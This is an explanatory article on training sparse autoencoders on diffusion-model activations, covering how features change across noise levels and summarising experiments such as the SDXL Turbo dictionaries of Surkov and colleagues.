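# Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models and features that change with the noise level

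## Diffusion models and sparse autoencoders: what the question presupposes

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, audio or other data by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a much simpler network that researchers train on another network's internal activity, hoping to split that activity into parts a person can recognise and edit, such as an object or a style. Researchers developed the technique mainly on language models and have since applied it to diffusion models. This is more complicated because a diffusion model runs the same network many times, on an input that grows steadily less noisy. A part that appears while the input is mostly noise may have no counterpart once the picture is nearly finished, or it may persist but change meaning.

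### From noise to image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later image models build on. It starts by ruining images:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, written as a long list of pixel values, and $\epsilon$ is a list of the same length, made up of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The timestep $t$ is a whole number from 1 to $T$, and a higher timestep means more noise. The number $a_t$, which most papers write as $\bar\alpha_t$, lies between 0 and 1, shrinks as $t$ grows, and determines how much of the image remains in the mixture $x_t$. It equals the product $a_t = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t)$, where $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ is a schedule of small noise amounts.

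Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ timesteps and increased $\beta_t$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.72 and the noise 0.69 at timestep 250. At timestep 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and by timestep 1000 the image weight has fallen to 0.006. The noise therefore has more than three times the weight of the image for half of all timesteps.

The network's job is to find the noise. Each round of training draws an image, a random timestep and some noise, mixes them by the formula above, and hands the network both $x_t$ and $t$. The network returns a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

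$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2 .$$

A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image, because $x_t$ and $\epsilon$ determine $x_0$ through the first equation. The difficulty of the prediction depends heavily on the timestep. At a low timestep, nearly all of the image is visible and only fine detail is missing. At timestep 900, almost none of it is visible, and the prediction that minimizes squared error is an average over all the images that could have produced $x_t$.

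Generation runs the process backwards. It begins with pure noise $x_T$ and repeats, for $t = T, T-1, \dots, 1$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Each pass subtracts a small share of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$, except on the last pass, which adds none. The timestep counts down during generation, from the noisy early steps to the nearly finished late steps. Later samplers, the rules for moving from one noise level to the next, use far fewer than a thousand timesteps, commonly fifty.

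Ho and colleagues trained a single network for all thousand timesteps, rather than a separate denoiser for each. The network uses the same weights at every timestep and receives the timestep as an extra input, encoded as a vector of sines and cosines.

### The networks, the prompt and the shortcuts

Running a network hundreds of times on full-size pixels is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore compressed the image first and ran the whole diffusion process on the compressed version, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end. This is the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image generators. (The compressing network is also an autoencoder, but it has nothing to do with the sparse kind.)

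Their denoiser is a U-Net, a network built mostly from convolutions that shrinks the image grid stage by stage and then enlarges it again. The text prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a row of vectors. Every position in the image grid produces a query vector $Q$, every text vector produces a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

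with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. In words, each image position measures how well its query matches each piece of the prompt and takes in a weighted average of the values. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how Stable Diffusion's U-Net interleaves such layers at several resolutions. They are a natural place to look for meaning, since this is where words reach the picture, and many sparse autoencoders for diffusion models sit there.

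Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture of most language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the compressed image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 256-by-256-pixel image compresses to a 32-by-32 grid, which two-by-two patches divide into 256 tokens. Their largest network has 28 blocks and represents each token as a vector of 1,152 numbers. According to *oboro* (2025), U-Nets such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL were the mainstream until about 2023. Transformers have since taken over, including in Stable Diffusion 3.

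The way a diffusion transformer takes in the timestep can affect whether its features stay stable across noise levels. In the variant that worked best for Peebles and Xie, each block uses the timestep and the class label to compute a scale and a shift for each of those 1,152 dimensions, and applies the same scale and shift to all tokens. It also computes a factor that multiplies the output of the block's layers before they add it to the running total. The timestep can therefore rescale, shift or suppress activations throughout the block, so two activations that carry the same content at different noise levels need not be similar vectors.

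An *activation* is the vector that a layer of the network produces at one position of the image or text. Many papers instead study the block update, which is the block's output minus its input.

At generation time most systems add classifier-free guidance, a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the condition, such as a class label or a prompt, with an empty placeholder $\varnothing$ at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each generation step they ran the network both ways and exaggerated the difference. In Peebles and Xie's notation, with $c$ for the condition,

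$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

Setting $s = 1$ gives ordinary generation, and a larger $s$ increases fidelity but reduces variety. With guidance, every layer has two activation vectors per position at every step, one from the run with the prompt and one from the run without it. A paper has to specify which of them its autoencoder took as input. Editing only one run also changes the formula's result differently from editing both.

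Some diffusion models need only a few steps to generate an image. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) trains a fast student model to match a slower teacher's denoising and to fool a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. A student distilled from SDXL in this way needs one to four steps, and with four it outperformed SDXL at fifty. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) applies a similar method to Stable Diffusion 3. In a user study, the four-step student equalled its fifty-step teacher in image quality but followed the prompt slightly less well. A one-step model has activations at only one noise level, so it is easy to start with but poorly suited to studying whether features persist across noise levels.

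### What a sparse autoencoder does

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so analyzing a network neuron by neuron mostly fails. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hypothesis about why neurons behave this way, called superposition. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but the network can still represent thousands of concepts by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. On this view, the units to look for are directions, which outnumber the neurons.

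A sparse autoencoder searches for those directions. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned set, the dictionary, and training rewards it for getting the activation back. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use the form that most of the diffusion work has adopted. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary with $n$ features,

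$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

The vector $b$ is a learned offset, roughly the typical activation. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, and the result $z$ is the code. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is the offset plus $k$ directions, each multiplied by its score. The loss is $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. Cunningham and colleagues had instead kept all positive scores and added a penalty on their sum. That also yields sparse codes, but it shrinks every score towards zero, and the number of active features has to be tuned by trial and error.

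This example uses invented numbers. Each activation has three numbers, the dictionary has four features, $k = 2$, the offset is $b = (1, 0, 1)$, and each feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction. One image position has the activation $(3, 0.5, 2)$ at a late step and $(1.4, -1, 1.5)$ at an early, noisy one. Subtracting the offset leaves $(2, 0.5, 1)$ and $(0.4, -1, 0.5)$.

| Feature | Direction | Score, late step | Code, late step | Score, early step | Code, early step |
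|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

At the late step the reconstruction is $b + 2.0\,(1,0,0) + 1.1\,(0,0.6,0.8) = (3, 0.66, 1.88)$. The squared error is 0.04, against a squared distance of 5.25 between the activation and the offset, so two features account for more than 99% of that distance. At the early step the same dictionary returns $(1.4, 0, 1.5)$ and misses the $-1$, because no feature points in that direction. It accounts for 29% of the squared distance from the offset. Training only on late-step activations would not have pushed the dictionary to learn the missing direction. Feature 3 has also replaced feature 4 in the code. Someone comparing the codes might conclude that one concept had replaced another, although the two features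 differ substantially only in their second number.

Averaged over many activations, this share is the explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

with $\bar x$ the mean activation. Zero means the autoencoder does no better than always answering with the mean. Some papers report the second term alone, the fraction of variance unexplained. In a diffusion model the choice of mean needs watching. If the typical activation drifts from one timestep to the next, an autoencoder scored against a single mean for all timesteps earns credit merely for reproducing the drift, and its figure is not comparable with one computed inside a single timestep.

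A good score is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate entry for each activation, but nobody would learn anything from it. They also replaced real activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features. The autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance on a common measure that compares the damage with that from deleting the layer's activations. Yet GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

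Training also commonly produces dead features, which stop firing, never recover, and waste capacity. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of a dictionary die. Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error, reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, dead features still multiplied at very sparse settings despite such a loss term, though many of them turned out to fire very rarely. This could also be a problem for diffusion models, because a feature that the network uses at only a handful of timesteps will look rare in training data that mix all timesteps.

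People want a dictionary to give them features they can name and use. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in a small language model that fired almost only on apostrophes, whereas the single neuron-like dimension most tied to apostrophes also carried other information. Subtracting the feature mainly lowered the probability of a following "s", as hoped. Adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs is called steering, and in image models it is the usual test of whether a feature has any effect.

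Researchers still dispute how far to trust results from sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of language models and lists many cautions. One concept can split across several features, or a specialised feature can absorb part of a general one, so an inactive feature does not show that the information is missing. In several of the settings tested, automatic interpretability scores were similar for trained networks and networks with random weights. Some reported advantages over simpler classifiers shrank once those classifiers were set up fairly. In a benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, a plain difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the sparse-autoencoder version scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the survey does not attribute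 the whole gap to the autoencoder. Splitting and absorption are the most relevant cautions for diffusion models, because when a feature vanishes between two noise levels, the network may have dropped the concept or the autoencoder may be representing it with a different feature.

### The same position, many times over

The language models on which these methods were developed normally compute the activations at each token position once. When the model predicts a token and appends it, the earlier activations don't change, because no position depends on later ones. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of 64 tokens, so one layer supplies 64 activations per passage, each with one code.

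A denoiser processes every position at every step. Peebles and Xie generated their test images in 250 steps, so one layer of their transformer, with 256 positions for a small image, produces 256 × 250 = 64,000 activations per image, and twice that under guidance. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the activations at one position as a trajectory through activation space rather than as separate vectors. Along this trajectory, a feature can switch on at some step, grow, fade, or hold steady while the rest of the network uses it differently.

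There is reason to expect stability, since the weights never change and Yeung and colleagues found that a linear formula can predict much of the activation at one timestep from the activation at its neighbour. But Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *TIDE* that the activations at high and low timesteps follow such different distributions that an autoencoder needs the timestep as an input to disentangle them. Both can be right, because small changes between neighbours can add up to a large one over the whole run. A dictionary that works well at one timestep may then work tolerably a few steps away and badly at the far end.

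Does a diffusion model need one dictionary, many, or one that takes the timestep as an input? Researchers have tried reusing a dictionary from one step, training a new one for each step, pooling all timesteps with or without the timestep as an input, and encoding whole trajectories at once. Separate dictionaries can fit each noise level closely, but feature 12 in one has no built-in connection to feature 12 in the next. A shared dictionary keeps the numbering consistent but may capture less of what is specific to each step.

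## What it means for a feature to be stable across noise levels

A feature can be stable across noise levels in three senses, and it may be stable in one sense but not another. Its direction may stay the same, so that the vector for "dog" is the same at timestep 900 as at timestep 100. It may activate on the same content in the same place, so that it is active on the dog's patches at every timestep. Or its effect may stay the same, so that adding a given amount of the feature changes the picture in the same way at any timestep.

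### Direction, firing and effect

Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The comparison is informative only if the directions were found separately at each noise level. A single dictionary for all timesteps gives each feature one direction by construction, so a perfect match is no evidence about the network.

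A feature can fire differently across noise levels even when its direction is fixed. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained one dictionary on four attention blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, and tracked which five features best represented a concept at each step. In a block on the downsampling side of the U-Net, the average overlap with the first step's five features fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during generation. Features in this block fired early and then weakened, while features in a block nearer the output strengthened, so the concept may have moved to another layer rather than disappeared. Some of the turnover could also come from the autoencoder, because its encoder adjusts every feature's score according to the timestep.

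A feature can also fire in the same places while its direction changes. Suppose that each activation has two numbers and that the network represents "dog" as (1, 0) at an early step and as (0.6, 0.8) at a late one. If each step had its own dictionary, both could contain a dog feature, and the two features would fire on the same patches. A map of where they fire would look stable, but the cosine similarity between their directions would be only 0.6.

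Whether the change in direction matters for steering depends on how the next layer uses the activation. If that layer adds half the second number to the first, the direction (1, 0) gives 1 and (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the two have the same effect. If it uses only the second number, they give 0 and 0.8.

The effect can change too while direction and firing hold. If the timestep-dependent factor on a diffusion transformer block's output is 2 early and 0.1 late for some dimension, the same feature along that dimension moves the running total twenty times as far at the early step. The arithmetic of sampling adds a dependence of its own, even if the network responds identically throughout. Rearranging the noising formula gives the clean image that a noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ implies:

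$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}} .$$

If steering changes the predicted noise by $\delta$, the implied image changes by $-\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}\;\delta$. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the multiplier has a magnitude of about 3.4 at timestep 500 and just under 1 at timestep 250.

Steering experiments suggest that one direction can work throughout a denoising run. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), which edits activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, a direction averaged over timesteps produced almost the same edits as separate directions for each timestep, though this comparison rests on two example edits. In *SHIFT* (2026), which steers diffusion transformers, a vector computed at the first step and reused at all the others matched vectors estimated separately at each step. *RL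 Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) replaces reward-based fine-tuning with constant vectors added to block outputs. One set of vectors for all steps raised the reward nearly as much as separate sets for early and late steps.

All three experiments added a vector over a range of steps and examined only the finished image. A few steps could have produced nearly all of the effect, so the results don't establish that the vector has the same effect at each step. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) instead edited Stable Diffusion at individual steps. Edits at the very first step changed coarse features of the image, and edits at later steps changed texture, for example by making a picture look like a cartoon. These edits also used different directions, so some of the difference may come from the directions and not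 from the timing.

### Scale, shift and rotation

When the same content produces a different activation at another noise level, the effect on a fixed dictionary depends on how the activation changed. It may be longer or shorter (a change of scale), the same vector may be added to every activation at that timestep (a shift), or the directions that represent content may turn (a rotation).

In a small example, each activation has three numbers, the dictionary's three directions are the coordinate axes, there is no offset, and $k = 2$. A patch of dog fur has the activation (3, 2, 0), where feature 1 stands for "dog", feature 2 for "fur", and feature 3 for something absent from this patch.

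| Change | New activation | Features that TopK keeps | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 0) | 1 and 2 | 0% |
| Scale: halve every number | (1.5, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 | 0% |
| Shift: add (0, 0, 4) | (3, 2, 4) | 1 and 3 | 14% |
| Rotation: "dog" turns from (1, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1.8, 2, 2.4) | 2 and 3 | 25% |

Halving the activation halves every score and leaves their order alone. This is exact only without an offset. For an activation $x$ scaled by $s$, the encoder computes

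$$W_{\text{enc}}(sx - b) = s\,W_{\text{enc}}(x-b) + (s-1)\,W_{\text{enc}}\,b .$$

The first term preserves the ranking. The second term is the same for every activation at that timestep, so it acts as a shift. It is small if the offset is small or the scale is close to 1.

Scale causes more trouble when timesteps share a batch. Yeung and colleagues use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of activations instead of $k$ for each one. They rescale the activations first. Without this step, timesteps with large activations would get more than their share of features. The squared-error loss has a similar bias with any form of TopK. Doubling an activation and its error quadruples the loss, so training on a mixture of timesteps favors those with the largest activations.

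In the shift example, feature 3 fires on every patch at that timestep, whatever the picture contains, and replaces "fur" in the code. The 14% understates the damage, because the content alone has a squared length of 13 and losing "fur" removes 4 of that, or 31%. Subtracting each timestep's average activation before encoding would fix this. Text diffusion models, which hide words instead of adding noise, appear to have the same kind of shift. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) divided the progress of generation into 100 bins and averaged the activations in each, which cancels most of what is specific to a single text. The averages moved along a consistent direction, and a probe trained to predict progress from activations ordered them almost perfectly.

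Rescaling and recentering cannot correct for a rotation. Representing "dog" now requires features 1 and 3 together, but TopK keeps only feature 3, so anyone tracking feature 1 would conclude that the dog had disappeared. The dictionary must also include the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and if directions keep rotating during the run, it must include several entries for one concept.

In real networks, these changes occur together. A diffusion transformer applies a separate scale to each dimension, and when these scales are unequal, they also change the vector's direction. For example, multiplying the first number by 2 and the second by 0.5 takes (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the original. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict a layer's output from its input, and corrects the input with a scale and a shift for each dimension, both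 computed from the timestep. Without this correction, the transcoders for text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. At least for those tokens, this kind of correction seems able to undo much of the change across noise levels.

### Measuring activations without a dictionary

Much of the evidence about how activations change between steps comes from engineers who want to speed up generation by reusing earlier computations. They mostly see changes of scale between neighbouring steps. *MagCache* (2025) reports that in the video models Wan 2.1 and Open-Sora, the updates at adjacent steps differ almost entirely in magnitude rather than direction. The ratio of magnitudes declines slowly, then drops sharply in the last few steps. In *AB-Cache*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue from the mathematics of numerical integration that the whole network's output at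 one step is approximately a multiple of its output at the previous step. The multiple stays near 1 in the middle of generation and moves away from 1 near the start and end.

Tiny changes of direction can still add up. Two vectors 2 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.9994, but 45 turns of 2 degrees in the same plane make a right angle.

Yeung and colleagues measured longer gaps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They recorded the block update of the cross-attention layer in the U-Net's middle block, during the run with the prompt. At that layer, the image is an 8-by-8 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. By cosine similarity, the first 10 to 15 of the 50 steps formed one group, and the rest formed a much longer one in which activations differed mainly in scale.

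They then kept only some of the steps and replaced every activation with the most recent one kept, multiplied by the best-fitting factor for that image and position. Over 256 images, the average relative squared error was 0.048 when they kept every 5th step, 0.142 for every 10th and 0.414 for every 25th. After the best rescaling, a relative squared error of $e$ corresponds to a cosine of $\sqrt{1-e}$, so typical cosines were about 0.98, 0.93 and 0.77. The large error at a spacing of 25 fits the grouping, because the first step's activation then replaces those of the next 24 steps, about half of which belong to the late group.

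However, if all activations in a layer share a large constant component, their cosine similarity will be high whatever the image shows. In another measurement, Yeung and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting each timestep's mean and dividing each dimension by its standard deviation at that timestep, which removes shifts and changes of scale. They then predicted each activation from the one ten steps earlier. Assuming no change explained 0.574 of the variance, and a linear map fitted for each transition and grid position explained 0.665.

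A rotation shared by all images is a linear map, so the fitted map would have captured it, but it could add little to the variance explained. In standardized coordinates, predicting no change explains $2\rho - 1$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the two steps. A value of 0.574 implies $\rho \approx 0.79$. Shrinking the earlier activation by this factor would explain about $\rho^2 = 0.62$. Everything else a linear map can do, including rotation, adds less than 0.05. The unexplained third of the variance is more likely to be content that entered or changed between the two steps, which is what the trajectory dictionary of Yeung and colleagues concentrates on.

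This holds for gaps of ten steps in one layer of one model. Yeung and colleagues' best linear map explained only 0.43 of the variance in DiT-XL/2, Peebles and Xie's largest transformer. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Yeung and colleagues measured the update of a whole transformer block there, over somewhat wider gaps in noise level.

Directions agree less well over the full range of noise levels. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) compares activation directions for image classes collected at different noise levels. The directions stayed aligned through the intermediate and late stages of generation, but those from low noise matched those from high noise poorly. This mismatch looks like a rotation, but it may be partly an artifact of how the directions were estimated. Classifiers trained on high-noise activations were weak, which suggests that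 these activations contain little information about the class, and directions estimated from them will be unreliable.

### Coarse structure comes first

Some content has no stable feature simply because it does not exist yet at the early steps. At timestep 500, the noise makes a single pixel unreadable. Averaging over a 10-by-10 square cuts the noise tenfold, to about 0.1, while a large patch of uniform color keeps its weight of 0.28. A network can therefore detect large shapes long before edges and textures, and generation proceeds in the same order. *DiffusionBrowser* (2025) reports that in Wan 2.1, coarse geometry appears around the fifth step and detail follows.

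*BlockDance* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this order inside diffusion transformers. Once the layout had settled, the outputs of roughly the first 20 of 28 blocks hardly changed between adjacent steps, while those of the deeper blocks, which work on texture, kept changing. The method therefore reuses the output of block 20 for a few steps at a time during the last 60% of the steps. This made generation 25% to 50% faster at comparable quality. Fewer steps could be reused for images with many objects, so how long the features stay stable depends on the picture as well as the model.

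The prompt also has most of its effect early. For *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues generated images for 1,000 captions with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 25 steps and measured the distance between cross-attention outputs at consecutive steps. (They call these outputs "maps", but their formula includes the multiplication by the values.) The distance fell towards zero within 5 to 10 steps, or 20% to 40% of the run, which is close to the 20% to 30% that the early group occupies in Yeung and colleagues' measurements. However, Liu and colleagues used an absolute distance, which would also shrink if the outputs themselves became smaller.

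Their test of the prompt's contribution is more persuasive. They replaced the prompt with an empty one during part of the run and computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a set of real ones.

| Model, 25 steps | Prompt at all steps | Prompt in first 10 steps only | Prompt after step 10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 53.3 |
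| SDXL | 24.6 | 23.2 | 108.7 |

How much a late prompt harms the images depends on how late it arrives. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 ran for 100 steps without the prompt for roughly the first quarter, FID worsened only from 22.2 to 26.4, but FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its own prompt. When Liu and colleagues froze SDXL's cross-attention outputs after step 10, its score on a benchmark for following prompts fell from 74.9 to 72.4, so the late steps still use the text to some extent. In *ELROND* (2026), the gradient that reaches a word of the prompt is largest at the highest noise levels, which also suggests that the prompt acts mainly early.

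Self-attention, through which image positions exchange information, shows the opposite pattern. In PixArt-Alpha, a diffusion transformer, Liu and colleagues recomputed self-attention only at every fifth step during one phase of the run. Compared with recomputing it at every step, doing this early raised FID from 11.3 to 12.7, and doing it late raised FID to 29.5. A dictionary trained on cross-attention may therefore look stable in the second half of generation, while self-attention layers in the same network still produce activations that earlier ones cannot replace.

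## A dictionary trained at a single step: SDXL Turbo

One way to deal with activations that change from step to step is to train a dictionary at a single noise level and check whether it still works at the others. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried this with SDXL Turbo, a fast student model made from SDXL by adversarial diffusion distillation. They present their work as the first to use sparse autoencoders to interpret a text-to-image diffusion model. The project's website, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, lists a 2024 version titled "Unpacking SDXL Turbo" and an updated version that adds the multi-step results. The new title refers to their claim that dictionaries trained on one-step generation also work when SDXL Turbo or SDXL takes many steps.

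### Four blocks out of eleven

SDXL Turbo's U-Net contains eleven transformer blocks with cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues deleted the update of one block at a time and compared the resulting images for five prompts. They chose four blocks near the middle of the network: down.2.1, the last on the downsampling side; mid.0, at the bottleneck; and up.0.0 and up.0.1, the first two on the upsampling side. They later measured how much each deletion changed the image with LPIPS, a distance between two images that tracks how different they look to people and is 0 for identical images. Over 20 prompts, deleting one of the four blocks gave an average LPIPS of 0.35 to 0.52, compared with 0.16 to 0.28 for the other seven.

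Several of the U-Net's convolutional blocks mattered as much or more, with scores up to 0.85, so the four dictionaries leave out parts of the network that have a large effect on the image.

Each of the four blocks has ten layers, and each layer contains self-attention, cross-attention and a small feed-forward network. The autoencoder receives the block update, which is the sum of what those ten layers add. The update therefore mixes the output of cross-attention, which settles early in a many-step run, with the output of self-attention, which keeps changing until late.

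### Training and reconstruction

Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo for one step on 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written image captions. They stored the block updates and trained a separate autoencoder for each block. An update has 1,280 numbers at each image position. The autoencoders use the TopK rule and the extra loss for dead features from Gao and colleagues, and no feature was dead at the end of training. The dictionaries had 640 or 5,120 features. The reconstruction figures are for $k$ = 5, 10 and 20, while the later editing experiments used $k$ = 160.

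The table gives the results for 5,120 features. The last two columns compare the damage to the image from replacing the block's update with its reconstruction and from deleting the update.

| Block | Explained variance, k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | LPIPS, reconstruction (k = 10) | LPIPS, update deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 67.8% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| mid.0 | 50.8% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
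| up.0.0 | 57.2% | 64.2% | 70.6% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| up.0.1 | 59.5% | 67.1% | 74.2% | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The dictionary for down.2.1 has the highest explained variance, yet its reconstructions change the image most. With $k$ = 10, they change it about half as much as deleting the block does, compared with a little over a quarter as much for up.0.1. (The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different prompts.) So explained variance is a poor guide to how much of a block's influence on the image the dictionary captures. A small error in a block that determines the layout can move objects, while the same error in a block that adds texture may be hard to notice.

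For down.2.1, widening the dictionary increased explained variance more than reducing sparsity did. With 640 features and $k$ = 5, the autoencoder explained 56.0% of the variance. Doubling $k$ raised this to 62.8%, while increasing the dictionary to 5,120 features instead raised it to 67.8%.

### Adding a feature under a mask

Because reconstructions alter the image by themselves, Surkov and colleagues didn't edit the code and decode it again. They added the feature's direction to the original update:

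$$u'_{ij} = u_{ij} + \beta\, m_{ij}\, f .$$

Here $u_{ij}$ is the block update at row $i$ and column $j$ of the image grid, $f$ is the feature's direction, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $m_{ij}$ is a mask that determines where the edit applies. The edit does not change the part of $u_{ij}$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

The mask can be the feature's own strength at each position. A positive $\beta$ then amplifies the feature wherever it already fires, and $\beta = -1$ subtracts exactly what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. A user can also draw the mask by hand and put the feature on any part of any picture. In the public demo of *One-Step is Enough*, users paint features such as tiger stripes or fur onto a generated image and choose the steps at which the edit applies.

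Many of the published examples do much more than switch a feature off. For down.2.1, the images that show a feature "turned off" use $\beta = -6$, which subtracts six times the feature's contribution and pushes the activation far in the opposite direction. These images show that the feature's direction affects the picture, but not what the picture would look like if the feature were simply absent.

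Another experiment isolates a single feature. The model runs with an empty prompt, and the block's whole update is replaced by

$$u'_{ij} = \gamma\, k\, \mu\, f ,$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average strength when it is active. The factor $k$ makes up for the other features that would normally be active too, and $\gamma$ adjusts the overall strength. The rest of the network still runs normally, so the result also reflects what the other blocks do with an empty prompt.

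### What the features do

Surkov and colleagues examined the features that were most active for a prompt describing a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In down.2.1, many of these features matched phrases of the prompt. Subtracting one removed the strings of lights in the background, subtracting another removed the umbrellas, and subtracting a third changed the type of suit. With an empty prompt, single features from this block often produced related objects. The block seems to determine what is in the scene and how it is arranged.

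The features of up.0.1 were harder to match to the prompt's wording. They changed light, shadow, color and the texture of hair, and with an empty prompt they produced texture-like images. Adding one of these features often had the opposite effect of subtracting it. For example, one feature shifted the image towards orange in one direction and towards blue in the other.

In up.0.0, features fired on small parts such as suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. Six of the nine that Surkov and colleagues examined changed the image as expected. Features in mid.0 also fired on recognizable things, but some responded to position more than content, such as the lower right part of faces or the left edge of the main object. Steering them had only subtle effects.

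Surkov and colleagues checked these impressions across whole dictionaries using CLIP, a model that scores how similar two images are, or how well an image matches a text. For each feature, they drew ten images from the 5% that activated it most and averaged the similarity over all pairs. They also measured how much an edit changed the pixels inside and outside the area where the feature was active. The pixel distances below are for $\beta = -10$, out of a maximum of 765.

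| Block | Similarity, features | Similarity, neurons | Pixel change inside | Pixel change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 148 | 116 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 69 | 32 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 105 | 38 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 125 | 27 |

(The caption of the original table gives inside and outside in the reverse order, but the accompanying text only makes sense with the order used here.)

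Random pairs of images score 0.57 on the similarity measure, and images from the same prompt score 0.89. The features are more specific than single neurons in every block, though only slightly in mid.0. The pixel distances support the view that the blocks have different roles. An edit in up.0.1 changes the selected area almost five times as much as the rest of the picture, while an edit in down.2.1 changes nearly the whole picture.

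For down.2.1, GPT-4o also wrote a caption for each feature, based on images that activated it to different degrees. The captions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.21 to their features' top images, compared with 0.12 to random images and 0.25 to images generated from the captions themselves, which serve as a practical ceiling. Images made by activating the feature alone on an empty prompt scored 0.19. This is good evidence for a causal effect, because GPT-4o had not used those images to write the captions.

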